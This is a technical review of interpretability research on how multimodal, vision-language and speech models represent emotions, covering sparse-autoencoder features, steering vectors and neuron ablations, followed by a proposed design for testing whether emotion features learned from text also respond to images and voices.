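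The 2025 paper had no human odd-one-out choices to compare with, so the team used people's ratings to calculate what they would have chosen. *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion* (Du, Lu and colleagues), described on a project page, is almost certainly a later version of the same paper, so the two count as one piece of evidence. It has the same lead authors, 2,180 clips and 30-number embeddings, and its "over 12 million" judgments match the sum of the 5.5 million and 7.1 million in the 2025 paper. The later version adds 30,000 judgments from 100 people, which the 2025 paper had suggested as a next step.

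*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) suggests that Gemini and GPT models resemble people only fairly coarsely. The researchers compared the emotions that people reported while watching videos with the models' estimates. They tried to match videos across the two sets of ratings using only the distances between videos within each set. They could often match a video to the right group of emotionally similar videos, but much less often to the same video.

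None of this shows that a single internal feature represents the same emotion in both text and images. A model with one feature for written sadness and another for pictured sadness could make the same choices as a model with a shared feature, as long as both features led it to the same answer. The odd-one-out study can't test for a shared feature, because its text and video results come from two different models.

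### Comparison with brain activity

Du and colleagues also asked whether training on images brings a model's emotion geometry closer to the brain's. They used existing brain scans of five people who had watched the same clips. For each small brain region, they measured which clips produced similar activity and checked whether the same clips had similar embeddings.

Qwen2-VL's embedding matched the brain data better than Llama's did. It also did better than embeddings made from human ratings, by up to 60% in some places. The advantage was clearest in areas involved in emotion and social understanding, such as the temporoparietal junction. The team concludes that learning from visual data is critical for an emotion geometry that resembles the brain's.

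The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visual training, because the two models come from different companies, differ in size and received different inputs. Qwen2-VL was given the clips that people watched in the scanner, while Llama was given a sentence that left out most of what was on screen. The researchers could separate training from input by giving both models the same written descriptions. If the vision-language model still matched the brain better, and the two models were otherwise similar, visual training would be a more plausible cause.

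The choice of clips adds another uncertainty. The team ran this analysis only on the clips whose brain responses a statistical model could predict best. They give the number of clips as 100 in one sentence of the methods section and 1,000 in another, and they don't say there which embedding the statistical model used. If it was Qwen2-VL's, the selection would have favoured Qwen2-VL.

The later version makes a weaker claim about human ratings, describing the accuracy as "matching or exceeding" theirs. It also compares Qwen2-VL's embedding with features for objects, motion and the meaning of the scene. The embedding did better than the motion features almost everywhere, but better than the object features mainly in higher-level areas. This makes it less likely that the match comes only from visual details, but still doesn't separate the effects of visual training from those of visual input.

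### Emotion features in image embeddings

There is little SAE evidence on emotion in images. In LLaVA-NeXT, it consists of a few features that Zhang and colleagues steered by hand. The most detailed work on a joint embedding model appears in two posts on a researcher's own website, so probably nobody else has reviewed it.

The first post, *Decoding Emotion in Vision-Language Models*, uses an SAE with 262,144 features, trained on SigLIP's embeddings of 210 million images from Reddit. The researcher ran it on EMOTIC, a set of about 23,000 pictures labelled with 26 emotions, and averaged each feature's strength over the pictures with each label. The strongest features for "peace" respond to people tanning their legs at the beach, people passed out on couches, and priests giving sermons. Those for "sadness" respond to soldiers' funerals, obituary photos and safari animals fighting.

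These are mostly scenes associated with an emotion, and few are facial expressions. One of the sadness features responds to Ghana's "dancing pallbearers", who became a popular internet joke in 2020. It probably ranks high because it responds to coffins. A label such as "sadness" hides the fact that the feature would also activate on a picture most people find funny.

The follow-up, *Emotion Bias in Vision-Language Models*, looks for links between the emotion features and gender, age and culture. The strongest feature for "esteem" responds to male political leaders. The researcher tried to correct this bias by subtracting a "male" direction, but that also removed much of what marks the picture as showing a person, so the researcher added an "adult" direction as well. The result was only slightly more neutral. The bias could come from SigLIP's training images, the people who labelled EMOTIC,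 or Reddit, and the post doesn't separate these sources. The researcher also found the features biased towards Western culture.

The post compares this SAE with a smaller one, whose esteem feature favours film and television characters, and concludes that larger SAEs reveal more specific stereotypes. It calls the two SAEs "210M" and "1M". The first was trained on 210 million images, so "1M" may also refer to the number of training images. If so, the difference would come from the amount of data instead of the size of the dictionary.

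Both posts analyse only images. SigLIP also embeds captions, so researchers could test the same SAE on written descriptions of funerals or grief. Until they do, these features are evidence only of what the SAE associates with emotion in images.

### Using text-derived vectors on pictures of faces

The most direct comparison of text and images uses emotion vectors rather than an SAE. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built separate vectors from text and from images in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They covered the six basic emotions with three sets of stories, two sets of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), and computer-generated portraits and scenes.

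They followed the Anthropic recipe for stories and averaged over all image tokens for pictures. Within each model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. As in the Claude study, they subtracted the average across emotions, which makes the vectors in each set sum to nearly zero. So if matched pairs average a similarity of 0.2, unmatched pairs must average about −0.04.

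They then tested whether the emotions relate to one another in the same way in text and images. They fitted a rotation that aligned the text and image vectors for five emotions and applied it to the sixth. For AffectNet and the generated images, the similarity for the sixth emotion was 0.29 to 0.53. These values alone would exaggerate the result, because the six vectors add up to nearly zero and five of them therefore largely determine the sixth. Shuffled emotion labels are a fairer comparison because the same constraint applies to them. The real labels clearly beat the shuffled ones in all 27 cases for AffectNet and the generated images, but in only four of nine for RAF-DB.

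This test can't show that text and images share directions, because vectors from Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL also pass it even though their similarity before rotation is close to zero. Steering is a better test because it uses the vectors without rotation. The team added a vector to every image token of a face picture, usually scaled to half the average length of the residual stream vectors at that layer. They then asked the model how the person felt and measured the change in the log-probability of each emotion word. In Qwen3-VL, image-derived vectors raised the log-probability of the matching word by 4.96, which multiplies its probability by about 140. Text-derived vectors had similar effects in all three models.

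A further experiment suggests how two vectors can point in such different directions and still have the same effect. The team aligned the three models, averaged each emotion's vectors over all models and sources, and took the small space spanned by these averages. They split Qwen3-VL's image-derived vectors into a part inside that space and a part outside it, then added each part at the same length.

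| Direction added to the image tokens | Change for the matching emotion | Average change for the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Part inside the shared space | +5.39 | −1.62 |
| Part outside it | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| Random direction outside it | +0.19 | +0.22 |

The shared part makes up well under half of a typical vector's squared length but produces almost all of its effect. The rest probably reflects differences between stories and photographs, and between one set of photographs and another. Changing the source of the examples altered the relations between emotions more than changing the model did. For example, the disgust vector lay closer to the happiness vector in RAF-DB than in AffectNet.

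Rajaram and colleagues had no such success with word-derived vectors in LLaVA-NeXT. The two studies used different models, and averaging over 1,200 stories may give a better direction than using a single word. They also measured different outputs, and a one-word answer about a feeling is easier to shift than a description of a scene.

The lexical explanation could account for that one-word answer. In longer answers, the model described facial cues that fit the added emotion. With the happiness vector, it described a gentle smile on a face that AffectNet labels as disgusted. But it had already written "happy or amused" before describing the smile, so those words could have prompted the description. Two other results are evidence against a purely lexical effect. Removing the space spanned by the six vectors impaired emotion recognition far more than removing a random space of the same size.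 Steering also changed the emotion answer on 47% of RAF-DB pictures but the gender answer on only 2%.

I think this is the best evidence so far that a model can use one direction for an emotion in both stories and faces. It covers six emotions, and because the vectors are averages, it doesn't show that any single SAE feature does the same. The averaged vectors also worked in Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which weren't used to construct them. Gemma Scope 2 includes public SAEs for both models, so the vectors and SAE features could be compared directly in those models.

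### Tracing emotion from the picture to the answer

A happy photograph and a sad one usually differ in much more than emotion. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduced these other differences by using an image generator to make a neutral version of each emotional picture while keeping the rest of its content. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B both versions with the same neutral text and took the difference between their activations at the last input token. They averaged these differences over 250 pairs to make vectors for four emotions, and analysed the model's components on another 250 pairs.

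Adding the vectors had most effect in layers 16 to 22 and peaked at layer 19, where the rate at which the model expressed anger rose by about 40%. To find which attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) carry the emotion, the team ran the model on the neutral picture and copied in one head's activation from the emotional picture. They scored the head by how much of the difference it restored:

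$$R = \frac{I_{\text{patched}} - I_{\text{neutral}}}{I_{\text{emotional}} - I_{\text{neutral}}}$$

$I$ is the cosine similarity between a later attention output and the emotion vector. If $I$ is 0.1 for the neutral picture, 0.5 for the emotional one and 0.3 after the copy, the head's score is 0.5.

The team reports that in the middle layers, attention heads specific to one emotion move information from the image tokens into the question tokens, and that in later layers, heads shared by all emotions carry it into the answer. They also strengthened the heads and neurons they had found, without retraining the model, and report better results on a broad set of emotion tests.

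A sadness feature might therefore be active on the question's words because of the picture, even when it is inactive on the face. The emotional content in these experiments came from images, so they don't show whether the same heads also handle emotion in written stories.

### Emotion neurons in speech models

The strongest evidence for speech concerns single neurons. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) studied three language models that accept speech, using three sets of recordings with emotion labels. They measured how often each MLP neuron was active for each emotion, using only recordings whose emotion the model had classified correctly. One of their better selection methods scores a neuron by how much more often it is active for its top emotion than for the emotion with the next-highest rate.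 A neuron active on 60% of tokens in angry speech and 45% in happy speech, with lower rates for other emotions, would score 0.15 for anger.

They selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, then switched them off or amplified them. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three sets of recordings.

| Model | Switched off: same emotion | Switched off: other emotions | Switched off: random neurons | Amplified: same emotion |
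|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −13.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.7 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |

Switching off an emotion's neurons impaired recognition of that emotion but hardly affected recognition of the others. This result depended on how the neurons were selected. When Zhao and colleagues chose the neurons most often active for an emotion, switching them off in Audio Flamingo 3 lowered recognition of every emotion by about 35 points, presumably because almost everything the model does depends on those neurons.

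The neurons are in the part of the model that also processes text, so they could in principle respond to written emotion too. They could also be responding to the words in the recordings rather than the tone of voice, because an angry speaker often says angry things. Researchers could separate the two by measuring the same neurons' activity on transcripts, or on recordings of one sentence spoken with different emotions.

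### Steering the emotion of a synthetic voice

Work on text-to-speech models, which read text aloud, comes closer to separating words from delivery. *CoCoEmo* (2026) takes neutral and emotional speech by the same speaker and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a vector that can override the emotion the text implies. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) steers one token at a time, uses a separate classifier to evaluate the resulting speech, and then builds its vector from the tokens that contribute most to the emotion.

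*A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) mixes emotions by adding their vectors in chosen proportions, so a voice that is 70% sad and 30% angry uses $0.7\,v_{\text{sad}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{angry}}$. It then rescales the activation to its original length. All three methods steer the emotion a voice expresses and don't test how a model recognises emotion.

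The approach has also had limited success in a model that listens and speaks at the same time. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a linear classifier could distinguish four emotions using the model's activations, but the averaged vectors for those emotions barely differed. Among the high-arousal emotions, vectors for different emotions were almost as similar as vectors for the same emotion from different speakers. Steering produced the labelled emotion only for the one emotion whose vector was distinct from the others.

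Removing the component that the vectors shared did not solve the problem, because the remaining vectors had no steering effect. Keeping half of the shared component restored control over one of the merged emotions. Subtracting the average across emotions, which worked well for Claude and for pictures of faces, may therefore remove something needed to steer emotion in speech. The result comes from one compressed model and one set of recordings, and the model got 24% of words wrong before any steering. The researchers did not try SAEs, which might separate emotions that averaging merges.

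## How to test a text-derived emotion feature on other inputs

The text-only emotion study did not test pictures or voices because its team believed that nobody had built an SAE for a multimodal language model. Such an SAE does exist, which makes one kind of test possible but is not evidence for or against the study's findings. None of the studies described so far ran that test in full, by fixing a set of SAE emotion features from text and then measuring them systematically on pictures.

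### Three separate claims

To say that an emotion feature "works on images" can mean any of three things:

- Shared response: a feature that is active on written sadness is also active on pictured sadness.
- Shared arrangement: emotions that lie close together in the model's representation of text also lie close together in its representation of pictures.
- Shared effect: changing the feature shifts the model's answers in the same way for a text and for a picture.

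Each can be true without the others. Suppose a model's directions for written joy, sadness and fear are (1, 0, 0, 0), (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), and that its directions for the pictured emotions have the same numbers in the last two places instead of the first two. Both sets have the same arrangement, with sadness close to fear and far from joy. But written and pictured sadness are at right angles, so a feature pointing along one would not respond to the other.

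A feature can also activate without affecting the output, for example on image tokens in a late layer, where the model no longer uses them for its answer. Adding the feature's text-derived direction to a picture's tokens could make the model answer "sad" even if real sad faces never activate the feature.

### Choosing a model and a layer

The multimodal model should contain the same language model as the text study, or any difference in the results could come from the change of model. PaliGemma 2 is a natural candidate because it is built on Gemma 2, which has public SAEs, but the match is imperfect. PaliGemma 2 appears to start from the pretrained Gemma 2 models, while *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the emotion study, used SAEs for the instruction-tuned 9B version. Multimodal training also changes the language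 model's weights. The 10B version of PaliGemma 2 is the closest in size, but a researcher would have to measure how well the SAEs fit it.

A frozen language model avoids both problems. The SAEs from the emotion study would apply directly to the frozen Gemma 2 9B that Kravets and colleagues used, and the feature numbers would stay the same. The test should use the ordinary projector, not one trained with VISTA.

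Wu, Wang and colleagues ran their main Gemma analyses at layer 9, where swapping in the SAE's reconstruction did the least damage to the model's predictions on text. But image tokens in Gemma fit text features only in later layers, so their SAEs at layers 20 and 31 would be a fairer test of the features on images.

For a new study that doesn't need those exact features, Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 is more practical.

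### Measuring the fit on image tokens

Before looking at any emotion feature, the researcher should check that the SAE can describe image tokens at all. A suitable measure is the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained:

$$U = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x_n$ is an image token's activation, $\hat{x}_n$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over image tokens only. The average matters because image tokens have a lot in common whatever the picture shows. Suppose the average has a squared length of 100, the tokens' squared distance from it averages 9, and the SAE's average squared error is 6. The error is only 5.5% of the tokens' average squared length of 109, but it is 67% of the 9 that distinguishes one token from another, so the SAE has lost most of what is specific to the picture.

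An SAE can have low reconstruction error and still lose emotion information, which may account for little of the variance. A direct check is to train one classifier to recognise emotion from the original image tokens and another to recognise it from the SAE's reconstructions. If accuracy falls from 78% to 74%, the SAE is usable, but if it falls to 35%, an inactive emotion feature is not evidence that the model fails to represent the emotion.

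### Fixing the features from text

The features have to come from text alone. The researcher should also write down the list of features, the layer and the scoring rule before testing any pictures, because some features in a large dictionary will always seem to respond by chance. With 16,384 features and a 1% significance threshold, about 164 will seem to respond to sad pictures even if none really does.

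Many of the 164 features that pass by chance would also count as emotion features. The text study's rule selects 986 fear features at Gemma's layer 9, so about 10 of the 164 would be fear features. About 82 would fall in the full English emotion space, which covers half the dictionary. Someone who searched the pictures first and checked the text afterwards could easily report a dozen chance results as "cross-modal emotion features".

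Testing a short list fixed in advance reduces the problem. Wu, Wang and colleagues kept 45 of the 986 fear features for steering. If none of the 45 responds to pictures, an average of 0.45 will still pass by chance, and there is a 36% chance that at least one will, so a single pass doesn't show that any feature responds. If the features were independent, five or more would pass by chance only about once in 10,000 tries. But related features tend to be active together, so a better approach is to shuffle which picture in each pair counts as emotional, repeat this thousands of times, and count how many features pass each time.

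I would also narrow the list to features that are more active on emotional passages than on matched neutral ones and that change the model's emotion answer when ablated, as Shu and colleagues required.

### Separating sadness from tears and funerals

Each emotional picture needs a neutral partner with the same person, clothes, room and lighting. An image generator can make these partners, as in the study of emotional circuits in Qwen3-VL. Generators can leave traces in the images, so both pictures in a pair should go through the generator. Neither picture should contain writing, and the text prompt given to the model with each picture should be the same and mention no emotion.

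Even when the backgrounds match, a feature may respond to something that usually accompanies an emotion rather than to the emotion itself. For example, a feature for tears would pass a test for sadness that used only crying faces. To distinguish a tears feature from a sadness feature, the pictures have to include sad people without tears and people with tears who aren't sad, such as someone chopping onions. The table gives invented average strengths for two features.

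| Picture | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Sad, with tears | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sad, no tears | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Not sad, with tears | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Not sad, no tears | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A test that compared only crying sad faces with neutral ones would give a difference of 2.2 for both features. With all four kinds of picture, sadness raises feature A by 1.7 on average and tears raise it by 0.5. Sadness raises feature B by 0.15 and tears raise it by 2.05, so feature B responds to tears.

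The same design works for funerals, since the set can include pictures of mourners laughing and of people grieving in kitchens. The set also needs pictures of frightened, angry and disgusted people, because a feature that responds to anything unpleasant would also respond to sad pictures.

### Ruling out an internal caption

A multimodal model may turn a picture into something close to words before it answers. If the image tokens for a face come to resemble the word "sad" in later layers, a text feature for that word will activate there, which is weak evidence about how the model processes the face itself. Several checks make this explanation less likely:

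- Put the picture before the prompt and read the feature only at the image tokens. In most language models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the prompt can't influence the reading. Some models make an exception for image tokens.
- Give the model an unrelated task, such as counting the people, so that it has no need to name an emotion.
- Have the model caption every picture, then keep only the pairs in which neither caption mentions emotion. If the feature still differs within those pairs, an explicit emotion word in the caption isn't the explanation.
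- Compare the image tokens with the model's output vocabulary at each layer. A feature that becomes active several layers before "sad" and its synonyms become likely is probably not a response to the word.

None of these checks can rule out that the feature is responding to a caption the model forms but never writes. I think the test still has some value, because if a sad face reliably activates the model's concept of written sadness, that is a link between pictures and text. But it supports a narrower claim than a feature that responds directly to the expression would.

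### Random features and an averaged vector

One necessary comparison is between the emotion features and random features from the same dictionary, matched on how often and how strongly they activate on both ordinary text and neutral pictures. Matching on text alone would not be enough, because some text features activate on almost any picture.

The other comparison is with an averaged emotion vector built from the same passages. The researcher scores a picture by taking the dot product of its image tokens with the vector. If the vector separates sad pictures from neutral ones and the SAE features do not, the model has a usable direction that the chosen features miss.

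Running the emotion vector through the SAE's encoder gives a misleading picture of which features it contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* An emotion vector is a difference between averages, so it is much shorter than a normal activation and lacks whatever the averages have in common. The encoder's fixed offsets normally cancel that common part, so when it is missing, the offsets themselves activate features.

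Mayne and colleagues encoded a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The strongest feature had a strength of 95.0, and the same feature had a strength of 89.1 when they encoded a vector of zeros. Making the steering vector longer did not solve the problem, because it does not restore the common part.

An SAE also misrepresents features that the vector contains in negative amounts, because it can only give them an activation of zero. Of the features active on the examples used to build the vector, 51% were more active on the examples without the behaviour, so the vector should contain negative amounts of them.

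Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of examples separately, then subtracting one set's feature strengths from the other's. This method includes the SAE's error twice, once for each set, and they left testing it to later work. For emotion, it would give one list of differences between sad and neutral passages and another between sad and neutral pictures, and the researcher could compare the two lists feature by feature.

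### Steering pictures and text

To test whether the chosen features have a shared effect across images and text, the researcher adds their directions to the image tokens of neutral faces and asks the model how the person feels, then does the same with neutral passages. Using lettered answer options and varying their order makes it harder for a direction to change the answer just by making the word "sad" more likely. The researcher also asks about the person's clothes to check that the change is specific to emotion.

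The test also needs a vector built from sad and neutral pictures, which should steer the answer if the image tokens still affect it at that layer. If even this vector has no effect, the text features' failure there is uninformative.

Testing a feature at one steering strength is not enough, as the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen showed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner case in Gemma 2 2B. Steering a feature with a similar label down to −200 lowered the rate of such disclaimers from 97% to 61%. The text stayed fluent, but the share of answers written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, which no one could have predicted from the label.

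For a Qwen feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the topic seemed to disappear at high strength, but 89% of those outputs were word loops or nonsense. For a third feature, for humans creating art, the rate of philosophical vocabulary simply rose from 50% without steering to 99% with a boost of 500. The researchers screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features for further clean switches between two fluent styles and found none. They think this is partly because Qwen's text has already broken down at the strengths where its style changes, so the screen doesn't show that such switches are rare.

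Removing one feature at a time can also hide an effect. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together, 7 of 72 outputs kept a recipe's layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced this in 6 of 2,400 outputs. Suppressing any one of the three features at the same setting left recipes intact. Sadness features might replace one another in the same way, so the researcher should remove them both one at a time and together.

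The random directions also did damage, reducing the variety of words by about a third. A steering test on emotion therefore needs to compare the emotion features with random directions that cause the same distortion. With an unsteered baseline, researchers would mistake general damage for an effect of the emotion features.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher uses the frozen Gemma 2 9B with an ordinary projector, the smaller SAE at layer 20, and 30 sadness features chosen beforehand from text. The SAE leaves 22% of the variance unexplained on text and 35% on image tokens. Sadness is almost as easy to recognise from the SAE's reconstructed image tokens as from the originals, so the researcher runs the test on 200 sad-neutral pairs and 200 fearful-neutral pairs.

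| Measurement | Sadness features | Matched random controls | Averaged text vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features more active on sad pictures, at the 1% threshold | 9 of 30 | 1 of 30 | – |
| Pairs in which the sad picture scores higher | 71% | 52% | 84% |
| Pairs in which the fearful picture scores higher | 57% | 51% | 60% |
| Neutral faces called sad after steering (8% before) | 31% | 10% | 46% |
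| Neutral passages called sad after steering (8% before) | 44% | 9% | 52% |

About 0.3 of the 30 features would pass by chance, so nine passes is a clear result. With 200 pairs, a score unrelated to sadness would usually fall between 43% and 57%. The 71% is far above that range. The 57% for fear is at its edge, which is weak evidence that some of the features respond to unpleasantness in general.

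These numbers would be evidence that some of the features respond to both text and pictures, and that the set as a whole has an effect in both. The other 21 features may be specific to written situations, or the SAE may represent their visual counterparts poorly. The averaged vector does better than the features in every test, so the features capture only part of what the model's representations of text and pictures have in common.

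To test whether emotions are arranged the same way in text and pictures, the researcher repeats the measurement for the six basic emotions and calculates the similarity of each of the 15 pairs, once in text and once in pictures. Suppose the two sets of similarities correlate at 0.6. The six labels can be assigned in 720 ways. If nine of these, including the correct one, give a correlation of at least 0.6, a random assignment has a 1.25% chance of matching this well.

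Joy is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six, so a model that only separated joy from the rest could get a high correlation. Repeating the test without joy would show whether the correlation holds among the other five emotions, though five emotions allow only 120 reassignments.

### Holding the words fixed in speech

For speech, the equivalent of a matched pair is two recordings of one person saying the same sentence in different tones. "The parcel comes on Tuesday" can sound cheerful, flat or close to tears. Since the words are identical, a difference in feature strength between the recordings can't come from what the sentence means. The test requires a model that processes the sound directly, not a transcript.

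Sad speech also tends to be slow and quiet, so the set needs neutral recordings at the same speed and volume. Recordings whose tone doesn't match the words are useful too. If a text feature is active when someone describes a funeral cheerfully but inactive when someone reads the parcel sentence through tears, it is responding to the words rather than the tone.

Actors usually exaggerate, so a positive result with acted speech should also be checked on natural recordings, even though the words in those recordings can't be matched as closely. The reconstruction check comes first here as well. It matters more because the SAE would probably have been trained only on text.

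### How far to trust a single feature

The test assumes that a feature is stable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random initialization. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

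By this measure, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them when trained on a small model, Pythia 160M. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. Older ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable across runs than top-k SAEs, and larger SAEs were less stable than smaller ones.

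A sadness feature that responds to faces in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in another SAE of the same model. The researcher should repeat the test with several SAEs, choosing the features from text again for each one. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which makes it poorly suited to this. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs from different starting points at some layers.

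An SAE's training data also affects which features it learns. The interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines the refusal direction, an averaged vector that affects whether a chat model declines a request. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, SAEs trained on web text could not represent this direction with a few clear features, and the closest single feature steered the model less well than the direction itself. An SAE trained on chat data represented the direction better and gave better features for steering. This evidence is preliminary and covers one small model, but if web text differs too much from chat for this purpose, an SAE trained on text could easily miss emotion in image tokens.

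Even on text, simple methods often beat SAE features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The detection score is the AUC for recognising text that contains the concept. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

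| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Averaged vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | – |

Choosing the feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering, so a shared response is weak evidence of a shared effect. The word-counting classifier did almost as well as the best SAE feature. A feature can therefore appear excellent on text by tracking vocabulary, which is a good reason to test it on pictures without words. Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the features' automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader concepts.

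Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since shown in *Steering LLMs?* that better feature selection closes much of the steering gap. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After discarding features with little direct effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each site. Steering with these features scored about as well on several sites as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, had in the AxBench study, but prompting still did better.

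The comparison is not exact, because the tags are simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. But in their own runs, features with the usual automatic labels still did about as badly as before, so most of the gain probably comes from how they chose features and labels. A similar method could use labelled passages to choose emotion features.

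Despite the gain, the feature still needs to be compared with raw activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tests how well SAE features from Gemma 2 recognise answerable questions across datasets, and reports that classifiers trained on the residual stream outperformed the SAE features.

### Possible outcomes

The table assumes that the researcher fixed the features in advance and ran all the comparisons above.

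| Outcome | What it would support | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Features silent, and the rebuilt image tokens have lost the emotion | Only that this SAE describes pictures badly | Use an SAE trained on images, or an averaged vector |
| Features silent, SAE fits, averaged text vector separates the pictures | The model has a shared direction that the chosen features miss | Choose features again from text, or try another SAE |
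| Features and text vector both fail, but a classifier trained on pictures succeeds | The model represents the emotion differently in text and pictures at this layer | Test other layers |
| Even a classifier trained on pictures fails | The model may not represent the emotion at this layer, or the pictures may not convey it | Check the pictures with human raters |
| Features respond to tears whether or not the person is sad | A shared response to an object, not an emotion | Choose features again from text without that object |
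| Emotions are arranged alike, but the features stay silent | Shared arrangement only | Look for separate visual features |
| Features respond, but only the picture-derived vector steers the answer | Shared response without a shared effect at this layer | Steer at other layers and with sets of features |
| Text features steer the answer, but real sad pictures don't activate them | Shared effect only | Check whether the steering merely favours emotional words |
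| Features respond and steer both text and pictures, and random controls do neither | Shared response and shared effect in this model | Repeat with other SAEs and other models |
| A positive result disappears with an SAE from another starting point | A finding about one dictionary | Test the averaged vector, which needs no dictionary |
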